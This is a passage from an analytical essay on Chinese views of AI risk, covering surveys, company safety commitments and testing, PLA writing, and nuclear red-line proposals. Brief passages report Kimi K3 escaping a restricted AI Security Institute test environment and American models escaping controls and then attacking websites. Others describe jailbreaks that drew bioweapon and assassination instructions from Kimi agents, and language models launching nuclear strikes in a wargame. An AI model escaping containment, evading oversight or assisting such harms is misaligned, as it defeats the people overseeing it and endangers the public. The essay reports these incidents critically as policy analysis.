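Corvino and Li, both affiliated with Peking University, recruited students through the "Treehole" online forums at Tsinghua and Peking University, each open only to that university's current students. They paid each respondent a random sum between 3 and 20 yuan (at most about $2.80) and checked internet addresses to exclude outsiders. The forum restrictions and address checks make it fairly certain that the respondents were students at the two universities, but they may not have been typical, since each student chose whether to open a questionnaire about AI. The proportion of men matched the researchers' estimate for the two universities, about 60 percent, but that estimate was pieced together from departmental notices and blogs. The researchers did not make a similar comparison for fields of study.

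Readers need to take the figures from the body of the article. The summary at the top says that 31 percent of students wanted government regulation, where the full results give 85.3 percent. Apparently the first digits of 85.31 dropped out. The same fault seems to have turned 60.7 percent, the share who disagreed that AI would be safe without cooperation between China and the United States, into 7 percent. Anyone who quoted the summary would report that China's best students reject both regulation and cooperation. (The summary and the method also disagree on which university supplied 510 students and which 518, though this changes nothing of substance.)

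Strong support for regulation is consistent with little fear of extinction, because governments can also regulate AI to address other risks. When students ranked the risks of AI, surveillance or loss of privacy received the most first choices, at 27 percent, and misinformation also ranked high.

American figures in Corvino and Li's own article weaken their interpretation that combining optimism with support for regulation is distinctively Chinese. In a 2023 poll by the research group Rethink Priorities, 70 percent of American adults favoured federal regulation of AI, but most said they worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. They also ranked AI last among possible causes of extinction.

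Confidence in the state may also make people in China calmer about AI. Parents told The New York Times that they let their children use AI toys because they believed the government would not permit harmful ones. People who think this way want regulation and are calm because they believe they already have it. The national poll is consistent with this. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a short summary of the Chinese results by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, reports that 63 percent of respondents said AI needed regulation and 69 percent thought existing safeguards were sufficient.

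Students ranked misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's, last among five threats, below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. This is weaker evidence of low concern than it seems, because a person can rank a threat last while thinking all five likely. When students compared only the risks of AI, existential risk came second by first choices and third when Corvino and Li counted all the rankings.

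The direct question about a threat to humanity is more informative because students did not have to weigh one danger against another. Only 17 percent were worried. Half the students expected AI to become more intelligent than humans one day, so at least a third expected this without being worried about the threat. Dialogue participants who sign warnings tend to treat the worry as following from the expectation.

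Corvino and Li compare the 17 percent with an American YouGov poll in which 44 percent thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. But the 17 percent measures worry rather than perceived likelihood, and a year of news between the polls may also have changed opinions. The contrast probably reflects some real difference in mood, though we can't tell from it how large that difference is.

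### The public and the "enthusiasm gap"

In a survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 69 percent of Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweigh its risks, compared with 35 percent of US respondents. The 69 percent figure is the most quoted number on Chinese opinion, and both The New York Times and Wang used the two figures to describe public opinion in the two countries.

Gillespie and colleagues drew their respondents from panels run by Dynata, a company that supplies people for online surveys. Their full report, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), acknowledges that the Chinese sample was more urban than the population and that people over 65 made up 10 percent of it instead of the expected 17. Seventy-six percent of the respondents had a university degree.

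Nearly one in five people in China has a university-level education, according to an official survey reported by CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster. The share would be higher among adults alone, because the total includes children. But Chinese statisticians define university education broadly, and the 2020 census included junior college, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Communiqué of the Seventh National Population Census (No. 6)*. Adjusting for these differences would not bring the share close to 76 percent.

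Gillespie and colleagues repeated their comparisons, adjusting for age and education, and the differences between countries remained. So the large number of graduates probably doesn't explain why China looks so much more positive than America. But this kind of adjustment can't correct for whatever leads a person in China to join an online panel, and the 69 percent figure still isn't an estimate for farmers or pensioners.

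The question was also narrower than the headlines suggested. Gillespie and colleagues asked people whether the benefits outweighed the risks "for you personally", not for humanity, and randomly assigned each respondent to consider generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring or AI in general. Someone who answered yes with quicker hospital diagnoses in mind hasn't told us anything about superintelligence. A separate question listed 13 possible harms, including job loss, cyberattacks and system failure, but not extinction or loss of control.

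Two thirds of the Chinese respondents reported at least moderate concern about the listed harms. This was the lowest share among the 47 countries, but the highest, in Greece, was only 87 percent. Job loss was the top concern in China or tied for first. These answers suggest that dangers such as unemployment do not feel remote, at least to graduates in cities, although Bai Guo, a business professor in Shanghai, had told The New York Times that they still did to Chinese consumers.

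Gillespie and colleagues had also asked some of the same questions in 17 countries in 2022. Between the two surveys, the average worry score fell from 2.6 to 2.4 in China but rose in the other 16 countries. Trust in AI also fell in China, so the drop in worry wasn't part of a general rise in enthusiasm.

Ding had warned about such comparisons years earlier. Robert Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, had told an audience that everyone who goes to China talks about how optimistic its citizens are, and said he had not been there himself. Ding looked for better evidence and found the World Risk Poll, in which only 9 percent of Chinese respondents expected intelligent machines to cause mostly harm.

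He was cautious about that poll for two reasons. The interviewers had left out Xinjiang and Tibet, which have about 5 percent of the population, and about a fifth of the Chinese respondents answered "don't know", while hardly any Americans did. People in some cultures are more willing to give that answer than people in others, so part of an apparent difference in opinion may come from how people deal with questions they find hard.

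The size of the problem depends on what the undecided people thought. If Ding's undecided 20 percent would have split like everyone else, the share expecting harm would rise from 9 to about 11 percent. If they were all pessimists who preferred not to say so, the share would be 29 percent. The poll can't show which case is true, though the second is far-fetched.

Ding also cited polls that didn't fit the idea of an enthusiasm gap. In one, 77 percent of Americans were positive about AI's effect on work and life over the next ten years. In another, only 17 percent of Chinese respondents accepted private companies' use of facial recognition, compared with 30 percent of Americans. Neither poll refutes the gap, since the first did not cover China and the second concerned one unpopular use of AI, but they do show how much poll results depend on the question. Ding concluded that he didn't know whether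 the Chinese public was more optimistic.

Newer polls add evidence that the gap is real. The polling company Ipsos found in 2022 that 78 percent of Chinese respondents and 35 percent of Americans saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI. Gillespie and colleagues later found almost the same figure for Americans and a somewhat lower one for Chinese respondents. Educated Chinese internet users are very probably more positive about everyday AI than their American counterparts. But online panels may be most likely to miss the people who told interviewers in 2019 that they had no opinion, and the views of that group remain largely unknown.

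### Whether respondents answer frankly

Corvino and Li thought most of their questions were apolitical and therefore fairly safe to answer. They named two exceptions, regulation by the Chinese government and cooperation with the United States. Students leaned towards the government's position on both. The survey was anonymous, but students had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid. Corvino and Li admitted that fear of repercussions was hard to control for.

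Fear would not distort every answer in the same way. Students who wanted to sound loyal had reason to endorse regulation and perhaps to be optimistic about AI, which the Party promotes. They had no such reason to deny that AI threatens humanity, since Chinese leaders themselves say that AI must stay under human control. Fear is therefore a poor explanation for the 17 percent. Students also named surveillance as their greatest concern, an odd choice for people trying to please the authorities, although some may have been thinking of surveillance by companies.

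Researchers can use a list experiment to measure opinions on sensitive subjects. They give half the respondents a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus one sensitive statement, then ask everyone only how many they agree with. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who hold the sensitive view, without any individual revealing an opinion. None of the surveys in the table reports using this method.

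Wang argues that Chinese acceptance of AI should not be taken at face value because the state controls what people read and has dismantled the groups that might turn private concern into public pressure. On this view, even an honest answer may reflect an opinion that censorship helped to form. Such an answer is good evidence of what the respondent thinks now, but a poor guide to what she would think after a serious accident that the censors failed to hide.

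Translation can distort survey results even when respondents answer frankly. Corvino and Li could not translate "transformative AI" literally, so they used "frontier AI" instead. Gillespie and colleagues had the questions translated into Chinese by one translator and back into English by another. This method catches many errors but can miss an ambiguity that carries through both translations. For example, the researchers asked whether AI applications are "safe and secure to use", and a single Chinese word, *anquan*, can stand for both adjectives.

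### How respondents compare with the dialogue participants

The people Westerners meet at dialogues most resemble the respondents to Zeng and Sun's survey, partly because they helped make the survey. The students seem much less alarmed, but some of the gap between 68 and 17 percent comes from the questions. Zeng and Sun asked about a machine that by definition equals or surpasses humans in everything, while Corvino and Li asked how worried people were about AI in general. One person could consistently answer that strong AI would be an existential risk and that she isn't worried, because she doesn't expect it soon or trusts others to control it.

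Views on policy differ less. Most students, like the dialogue participants, wanted regulation. Most also rejected the statement that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between the two countries, though students who expected AI to be unsafe even with cooperation would also have rejected it. Huang Tiejun signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, but only about a third of respondents in either survey supported one.

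None of these surveys asked a national sample about loss of control. None sampled engineers at the leading AI companies or officials as separate groups, and none asked people to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of falling behind the United States. Corvino and Li's question about a pause comes closest to the bargain that American advocates of a slowdown have in mind, because they specified that the pause would be worldwide. Thirty-five percent of the students supported it and 43 percent opposed it. Corvino and Li did not ask the opponents whether they would change their minds if China could verify that American companies had stopped.

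## Companies that build Chinese AI models

Engineers and executives at China's leading AI companies rarely take part in the surveys or dialogues, so outsiders know less about their views than about those of professors. In September 2026 Olcott, Leahy and colleagues reported for the Financial Times that executives and investors at leading Chinese AI groups saw no serious internal discussion of catastrophic or existential risk. An investor in two language-model companies said that safety hardly ever came up in investor meetings. The investor added that researchers had recently begun to talk about it, but far less than in America.

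The investor spoke anonymously, and so had little reason to repeat a company line. But the journalists quoted only a few people, and people are unlikely to talk about extinction in an investor meeting. Other evidence comes from what the companies have signed, what they do before they release a model, and what their founders tell Chinese audiences.

### Reasons for executives to keep quiet

Academics dominate public debate on AI policy in China, as Sheehan has noted, and executives have had good reason to leave it to them. Singer and Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment write that between 2020 and 2022 the Chinese authorities halted the financial company Ant Group's share listing at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in the United States.

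AI companies began to attract similar attention after DeepSeek, a start-up in the eastern province of Zhejiang, released its R1 model in January 2025. Provincial officials reportedly started screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders. Some of its staff reportedly gave up their passports because they had access to possible state secrets, and leading AI researchers were told to avoid travelling to the United States. Staff without passports can't attend dialogues abroad, such as those in Oxford or Venice, whatever their views on AI. Singer and Sheehan also expected companies to become more hesitant to set their own safety policies for advanced AI, in case these departed from what the Party wanted.

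Companies still try to influence policy in private. In April 2023 China's internet regulator published draft rules that would have required all of a generative AI system's training data and answers to be true and accurate. Large companies, especially Baidu, lobbied privately for softer rules, while scholars argued for them publicly. The final version, published that July, included many of the scholars' suggestions. A foreigner who followed only the public debate would have heard the scholars' arguments but not the companies'.

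### What the companies have signed

Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, has the clearest record of contact with foreigners on catastrophic risk. Its chief executive signed the IDAIS statement in Beijing in March 2024. Two months later, Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign safety commitments for AI developers at a summit in Seoul, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). ByteDance had a looser connection through Li Hang, who attended the same IDAIS meeting.

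Zhipu is an unusual company, however. It grew out of a university laboratory, and its founder, Tang Jie, is still a professor at Tsinghua. Hannas and colleagues collected scientists' doubts about language models, including his. So the organisers may have noticed Zhipu in the same way they noticed the Tsinghua professors. If so, we can infer little about the rest of the industry from its presence.

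Many more companies signed the domestic pledge of December 2024, which the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, part of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, published. The 17 signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, Zhipu and a subsidiary of ByteDance. (Singer and Sheehan later gave the number as 16.) The companies promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them in tests to find severe threats. They also promised to be open about what their most advanced models can and cannot do, and to set up internal structures responsible for security.

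"Severe threats" is Singer's summary of the test requirement. The phrase could cover mass death or loss of control, but a company could also keep such a promise by testing only for much smaller harms. According to AI Frontiers, the companies renewed the pledge in July 2025 under CnAISDA, with slightly more emphasis on preventing risks from the most advanced models. DeepSeek was not among the companies listed in the renewal. It might have lost interest or been avoiding publicity after months of official attention.

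The domestic pledge covers much more of the industry than the foreign dialogues do, but signing it is weaker evidence of concern. The alliance belongs to an institute under the industry ministry, and a company could easily have found it more awkward to refuse than to sign. Signing also does not guarantee action. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories to the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance was patchy elsewhere too.

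### What founders tell Chinese listeners

On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua and Zhipu held the AGI-Next meeting in Beijing. The speakers included Tang, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), Lin Junyang of Alibaba's Qwen team, and Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads AI research at Tencent. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translated about half of the Chinese transcript. Its editors highlighted the gap with America, AI for business customers, and how to get Chinese researchers to take bigger risks. Yao complained that people in China preferred "safer problems", by which he meant research that was sure to work.

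Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, rarely gives outsiders even that much. On 20 May 2026 he spoke privately to investors for nearly four hours, and a transcript spread online in July. Huxiu, a Chinese business site that published it, warned that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the text, which software had transcribed without separating the speakers. Li and Wen (2026) reported in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* that an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for the transcript.

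Liang described progress towards AGI as a staircase. DeepSeek was then working on agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Continual learning would come next, then models that could build their own successors, and finally robots. Liang's plan included this stage of self-improvement, which he called the "singularity", but the scientists who signed the IDAIS statement in Beijing consider it a red line for an AI system to improve itself without human approval.

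Liang also talked at length about "restraint", by which he meant commercial restraint, though a foreign reader looking for signs of caution could misread it. DeepSeek charged only enough to recover the cost of its equipment in ten months, and it did not fight to keep the many users who arrived in early 2025. Huxiu's five-part outline of the talk covers the company's vision, route to AGI, business, competitors and management. The six main points in iFeng Tech's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) are similar. Neither list includes the dangers of AI, although Liang might have mentioned them in passing.

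English readers could get a different impression from Xiao Qian, one of the Tsinghua scholars whom Western readers hear most often. In September she wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Liang and Tang had both recently discussed AGI in public, emphasizing safety evaluation and responsible deployment (Xiao, 2026). Her description fits Tang, but unless she had other remarks in mind, it fits Liang badly. He had spoken in private, and safety is not prominent in the accounts of his talk. According to Fortune (2026), he then suspended a new round of fundraising, partly because he was frustrated that his comments had reached the internet.

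Tang's letter to his staff of 11 July 2026, which Wall Street News published, is the strongest statement of concern from the head of a Chinese AI company. He announced a two-year plan with four parts: long tasks, self-directed agents, models that train themselves, and safety governance, which he said he most wanted to stress. He promised resources on the scale of ten billion, presumably yuan, for research into how a model's internal workings produce its decisions. He also wrote that work on superintelligence and on keeping it aligned had to advance together, much as Zhou Bowen has argued.

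In the same letter, Tang proposes letting AI systems rewrite their own code inside a secure test environment, so that they can develop faster than human engineers could manage. This would worry many safety researchers. Two years earlier, Zhipu's chief executive had signed the red line against self-improvement without human approval. The plan may not break that red line, since people at Zhipu would presumably approve the experiment. But engineers may struggle to understand what they are approving once a system has changed its own code many times.

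Tang's letter had several audiences. He addressed it to outside "partners" as well as employees, three days after some of Zhipu's early shareholders became free to sell their shares. He wrote that AI must serve national strategy and argued that real safety comes from openness, while Beijing was reportedly considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models. This doesn't make his concern insincere, but a promise to spend money on safety could also have pleased investors and officials.

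English coverage made Zhipu founder Tang sound less worried than he did in Chinese. Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies* named the first three parts of his plan but left out the fourth.

Other companies' statements are milder. The day before Tang's letter, MiniMax founder Yan Junjie told his staff that he would take no salary until the company achieved AGI. National Business Daily compared the two letters and described Yan's as mainly about the long-term commitment of the founder and his team. A DeepSeek researcher who spoke in November 2025 was more concerned about AI's effects on society. According to Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage*, he expected unemployment to become a problem in five to ten years and wanted technology companies to act as "whistle-blowers" about it. He said they would later have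 to become "guardians" of human safety. Lianhe Zaobao's *专家：AI安全须由个人企业政府共同承担* reported that Tencent's general counsel, Brent Irvin, bluntly advised against releasing an unsafe product when he spoke in Singapore in September 2026, but he was discussing legal liability.

Yao Shunyu sounded more concerned by November 2026, when he told an audience in Hong Kong that models' ability to help with cyberattacks, and soon with biology, would reach a level "where it's actually possible to do harm" (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). He may have changed his mind, since models had improved a great deal since January. But he was also speaking at a different kind of event, and about misuse by people rather than loss of control.

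### What companies publish before a release

To measure how often Chinese companies publish safety tests, the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, had a published safety result that readers could match to the specific model, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine models had that result available by the day of release. No major Chinese developer had released an advanced text model with published tests for all three of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

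The 3.6 percent figure partly reflects how SemiAnalysis counted. According to the news site Arab48, researchers did not apply the result for a company's main model to its other sizes and versions. A company that released a model in ten sizes and thoroughly tested only the largest would therefore score 10 percent. The count also goes back to 2021, when few developers anywhere published such tests, and it includes no American figure for comparison. SemiAnalysis warned that companies may have run tests without publishing them. The finding about dangerous abilities is more informative because it doesn't depend on how many versions a company releases.

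The companies say they do test their models. DeepSeek says it assesses safety and red-teams its models throughout development, and it advises users of its agents to limit the agents' permissions and require human approval for important actions. Alibaba and Tencent have published their own safety principles or frameworks, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*. SemiAnalysis did not count such general statements because outsiders can't easily check them.

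The most detailed Chinese work on catastrophic risk has come from outside the companies. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models that used software from the British government's AI Security Institute. AI Frontiers names Tsinghua University as a leading producer of safety research. A Western reader would be wrong to treat these publications as typical of the Chinese companies whose models most people use.

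### What outside testers and hackers have found

Independent tests have found weaknesses in several Chinese models. In May 2026 Tech Policy Press cited an evaluation in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was less reliable than American models at refusing to help make biological weapons. Mint later reported that Moonshot was conducting a review after researchers got Kimi agents to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons. These results suggest that Moonshot had put less work into safeguards than its American competitors, or had done that work less well, but they don't show how much the model could help a terrorist.

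In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped a restricted test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The escape is closer to the loss of control that dialogue participants fear, but it is poor evidence that Moonshot is indifferent to safety, because OpenAI and Anthropic publish far more about safety, yet their models had also escaped controls that summer. Those models then attacked other organisations' websites, which Kimi did not try to do.

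In the second half of 2026, several companies became more careful. Ding and Anderson reported in November that Tencent had reduced its Hy4 model's ability to assist cyberattacks before releasing it, and that Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest main Qwen model without the weights, the internal numbers that anyone could otherwise have downloaded and altered. This was a significant change, because Chinese companies had made open models central to their appeal abroad.

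The companies may have been responding to the government. In October the commerce ministry had proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. That month the security company CrowdStrike had said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. The timing fits compliance at least as well as it fits new concern about AI risk, and it suggests that companies can act more safely even if their executives never start to worry about catastrophe.

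### Indifference or caution

Executives' silence could mean that they don't care about catastrophic risk, or that they care but avoid public politics. If caution were the whole explanation, they would probably talk about the danger more freely in private. The little evidence from private settings suggests they don't. Liang spoke to investors for hours without making danger a main theme, and the people interviewed by Olcott and colleagues described little discussion inside the companies. Loss of control is also a fairly safe subject in China, since Xi himself warns about it.

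Caution still explains part of the silence. A founder who avoids all journalists will not be quoted on safety, even if it is the one subject he could discuss without trouble. Liang had reason to be wary, because the reports that frustrated him included his comments on DeepSeek's dependence on American Nvidia chips.

An executive at a Chinese AI company gave Olcott and colleagues another explanation. DeepSeek and Moonshot want to build AGI, the executive said, but generally assume that American companies will get there first and will have to answer the ethical questions. Meanwhile, the Chinese companies concentrate on catching up and making money. Eric Xu of Huawei made a similar point when he wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to be dangerous. People who think this way may accept much of what the dialogue participants say about AGI and still see no need to act yet. Their argument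 for waiting gets weaker as Chinese models approach American ones.

Some executives may also regard managing the danger as the government's job. In May 2026 three government bodies issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and tells developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour. A company that follows such rules can reduce the risk even if its leaders never discuss it publicly.

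### Whether contact with foreigners goes with safer conduct

Western observers would know which companies to trust if the ones that talk to foreigners behaved more safely than the others. Zhipu's conduct is weak evidence that they do. Before it released the weights of its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026, it carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems. That was two months before the commerce ministry proposed its export ban.

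But Tencent and Moonshot, whose foreign contact is less visible, also limited their models that autumn. In 2025, Colville of the China Media Project tested three Chinese chatbots on a different subject, asking them to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models gave stock replies about government policy and named no programmes, while Alibaba's suggested some. These answers mainly reflect censorship rules that bind all three companies, so they show that foreign contact can change little on subjects where the state dictates the answer.

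Only one company is clearly engaged, which is too little evidence to say whether contact makes a difference. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by its percentages because companies name and count their models differently. It also did not include Xiaomi, another large developer. A better test would compare each company's main releases before and after its staff first joined a dialogue. Olcott and colleagues reported that some employees of leading Chinese laboratories have taken part in unofficial talks, but did not name them. Outsiders cannot make the comparison until organisers or companies disclose who took part.

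## The military and the security services

How the Chinese state will behave depends heavily on its armed forces and intelligence agencies. The PLA chooses which weapons and command systems to connect to AI. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, helps decide which uses of AI the state treats as threats. Either could also run a dangerous project in secret, whatever civilian regulators had promised foreigners.

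Advice from the scientists whom Westerners meet may not easily reach military and security officials. Xue Lan, for example, advises the State Council, but the PLA answers to the Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs.

### Civilians who speak about military AI

Officers and intelligence officials are also the hardest group to sample. No survey discussed above questioned them separately, and none of the thirteen people who appear repeatedly on the dialogue lists is a serving officer. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is the natural place to look for them because it deals with national security.

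According to Tsinghua CISS, the dialogue met 14 times between October 2019 and June 2026. That June, CISS published essays by five members of its AI project. In the essay on military uses, *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026), Qi Haotian, an associate professor of international studies at Peking University, said that both countries see AI as a key factor in the future balance of military power. Jiang Tianjiao, a participant who has proposed limits on military AI, teaches at Fudan University.

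Both men may know officers well, but Americans who learn about military thinking from a civilian professor hear it second-hand, and he decides which parts to pass on. Only some of the participants have published, and an officer could have attended all 14 rounds without being one of them.

### What worries officers about AI in battle

PLA authors write about AI for each other in journals that foreigners can read. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, draws on more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-affiliated journals, dated from January 2024 to July 2025, as well as statements by senior officers, opinion pieces and news reports. It focuses on how the PLA hopes to use AI in logistics and in its "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to destroying it.

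Much of this writing is about gaining an advantage. Major General Zeng Haiqing, for instance, described intelligent systems that would make "instant kills" possible. These writers also see dangers, but mostly not the ones scientists discuss at IDAIS.

A military author might worry about AI for at least three reasons. A system could fail in battle because it learned from poor data or because an enemy deceived it. Machines could turn a crisis into a war by reacting faster than leaders can think. Or people could lose control of a very capable AI.

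Worries about failure in battle are common in the journals. PLA authors complained of scarce data, weak algorithms and commanders who know too little about AI. They warned of backdoors in the software and of "information cocoons", in which people receive only a narrow selection of information and so make bad decisions. But Wang and colleagues found little discussion of escalation or uncontrolled AI.

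The researchers work at a RAND centre devoted to the geopolitics of AGI, so they are unlikely to have overlooked much discussion of uncontrolled AI. It is harder to explain why PLA authors wrote so little about it, though someone writing about supply depots, for example, has no reason to raise it. Wang and colleagues noted that Western literature routinely covers these problems, but much Western writing on loss of control comes from universities and AI safety organisations. American military journals from the same months would be a fairer comparison.

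Officers may also keep the most sensitive subjects secret. If the PLA had studied how an AI system might disrupt its nuclear command, it would almost certainly not publish the results where Americans could read them. So the lack of public discussion could mean that officers are not interested, or that they take the danger seriously enough to classify their work on it.

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that academic journals may not reflect what the PLA does in practice. Procurement records are a partial check because they show what the PLA will pay for, and McFaul, Bresnick and Chou published a study of its AI-related contracts in 2025. But contracts are better evidence of what the PLA wants to build than of what its officers fear. An order for target-recognition software isn't evidence of whether the buyer trusts it, though an order for equipment to test the software or shut it down might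 be.

### A general writes about AGI

On 21 January 2025, within the period that Wang and colleagues studied, the PLA's official newspaper printed a full-page article that covered all three worries, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025). Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng wrote it. Both were from the National Defense University, which trains the PLA's most senior commanders. Hu was a major general and the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. They wrote out the term for AGI in Chinese once and then used the English letters. Their translator took this to mean that they meant human-level intelligence, not the broadly useful AI that the Chinese term can also describe.

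Rong and Hu expected technological gaps between countries to lead them to send immature AGI weapons into battle. They also explained how AGI could make war more likely even if it reduced mistakes. Accurate predictions might make leaders overconfident and willing to gamble. If AGI also favoured the attacker, each side's best defence would be to strike first, and each would know the other had the same incentive. They cited a wargaming experiment in which language models "suddenly launched nuclear attacks".

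They repeated Geoffrey Hinton's remark that he had never seen a less intelligent thing control a more intelligent one, and asked whether people could control a powerful AGI, without claiming to know. They still wanted the PLA to "boldly embrace it and maintain caution", and to guard against a surprise attack by an adversary's AGI. They didn't propose to stop building AGI, and an editor added in an afterword that no one could halt technological development.

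Rong and Hu drew much of this from Western thinkers, as Gao Wen and his co-authors had in 2021. But they were writing for Chinese soldiers, so they probably didn't raise questions about control to please foreigners. The newspaper's editors check articles against military and Party positions, which suggests that officers are allowed to discuss the subject in public.

It is much less clear that many officers do. The translator saw no follow-up to the article and thought later PLA discussion had turned to practical matters such as buying and installing AI. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that the same newspaper printed one or two articles a month on AI and kill chains, or 19 to 38 over the 19 months they studied. The translator also considered it wrong to assume that no one at the highest levels in China thinks strategically about AGI. The article supports this only weakly, because it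 shows what two scholars at a senior academy thought, not whether any commander agreed.

### The security minister and a scholar at a related institute

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an account of AI's dangers on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine run by the country's internet regulator. He was writing for officials who have to carry out Party policy, and he first told them to study Xi's statements on AI, under eight headings. He called innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement" (translated in Cowhig 2026, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*).

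Chen then listed six risks, which the Chinese finance site JRJ set out at length:

- Hostile forces could use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours and threaten the Party's rule.
- AI could make cyberattacks cheaper and faster. Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of the change.
- Foreign spies could collect more secrets, and Chinese users could leak data by entering it into foreign AI products.
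- Countries with an advantage in AI could use export controls and industry standards to hold others back.
- Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions could disrupt society faster than the law adapts.
- AI is changing the nature of military struggle.

The list does not include loss of control. Chen did mention that outsiders could remotely take over the permissions of some AI agents, but that danger comes from a person hijacking the agent.

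Under his last risk, Chen wrote that whoever uses algorithms to perceive, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield. His example was the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, in which he said AI had moved from a supporting role to a key one. This risk, too, is not really about a danger in the technology, and an officer who agreed with him would want more military AI, sooner.

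Many of his remedies also involve building things. According to Lianhe Zaobao, he called for Party leadership, early warning, international cooperation and a platform for supervising AI security, but also for more research on chips and basic software and for new data centres.

Chen's article is a clear account of how he, as security minister, assesses AI's dangers, though Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) called it one of the clearest accounts so far of how China does. His ministry hunts spies and subversives, and other parts of the state have written about runaway AI. The internet regulator that runs the magazine also oversaw a framework in 2024 that considered the possibility of a future AI that copies itself and seeks power. In 2025 it added the principle of "preventing loss of control", as The Straits Times reported. Chen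 may have left out runaway AI because he doesn't worry about it, or because it was another agency's job.

Liu Chong wrote about the danger missing from Chen's list in an article published that same month for the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with ties to Chen's ministry. Liu proposed shared terms for dangerous autonomy in AI systems and for halting their training. Chen mostly told Chinese officials how to protect the country from its enemies, but Liu's proposal would be of little use unless foreigners accepted it too.

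A Westerner who read only Liu might conclude that Chinese intelligence shares the fear of runaway AI, and one who read only Chen might conclude the opposite. But they are different people with different jobs, so comparing them can't show whether either changes his message for foreigners. CICIR's ties to the ministry also don't make Liu's proposal the ministry's policy. The ministry might have wanted foreigners to hear it, or might just not have objected.

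### Red lines for nuclear systems

Jiang Tianjiao and Melanie Sisson of Brookings each published proposals shortly before Xi's planned visit to Washington in September 2026. Both had taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, they were most concerned that one country might mistake a machine's action for an attack ordered by the other.

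In Jiang's example, one country's defensive AI detects suspicious activity on a network and responds automatically. The other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone has found out what happened. This resembles Rong and Hu's concern about escalation, but Jiang's scenario doesn't require AGI or an AI with goals of its own, since software working exactly as its designers intended could start the exchange.

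To prevent such a crisis, Jiang proposed that AI should never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted protection for energy, finance and healthcare networks. Sisson proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure.

Jiang also asked the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they could not use the same phrase to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. For example, two militaries could both say that a human was in control, even if one required a person to approve every strike and the other let a person approve a mission and leave the strikes to software.

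He also suggested a military hotline on which one government could tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has questioned how useful the existing military hotline is. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023, and Freeman wrote that they might need days to agree on a response. The experts in the dialogue were planning for crises in which leaders have only minutes to respond, so a hotline for AI incidents would help only if someone on the Chinese side had permission to answer it.

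After the September summit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, though neither had publicly endorsed the dialogue's proposals. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She said news of any incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

The nuclear red lines build on a principle that Xi and President Joe Biden endorsed in November 2024, that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that this was an important point of agreement, as The Straits Times reported. But she also saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. A country can do this without breaking the agreement. For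 instance, AI could sort the warnings that reach a president, who would still make the final decision, though a bad warning could lead to the wrong one.

### Different fears or different words

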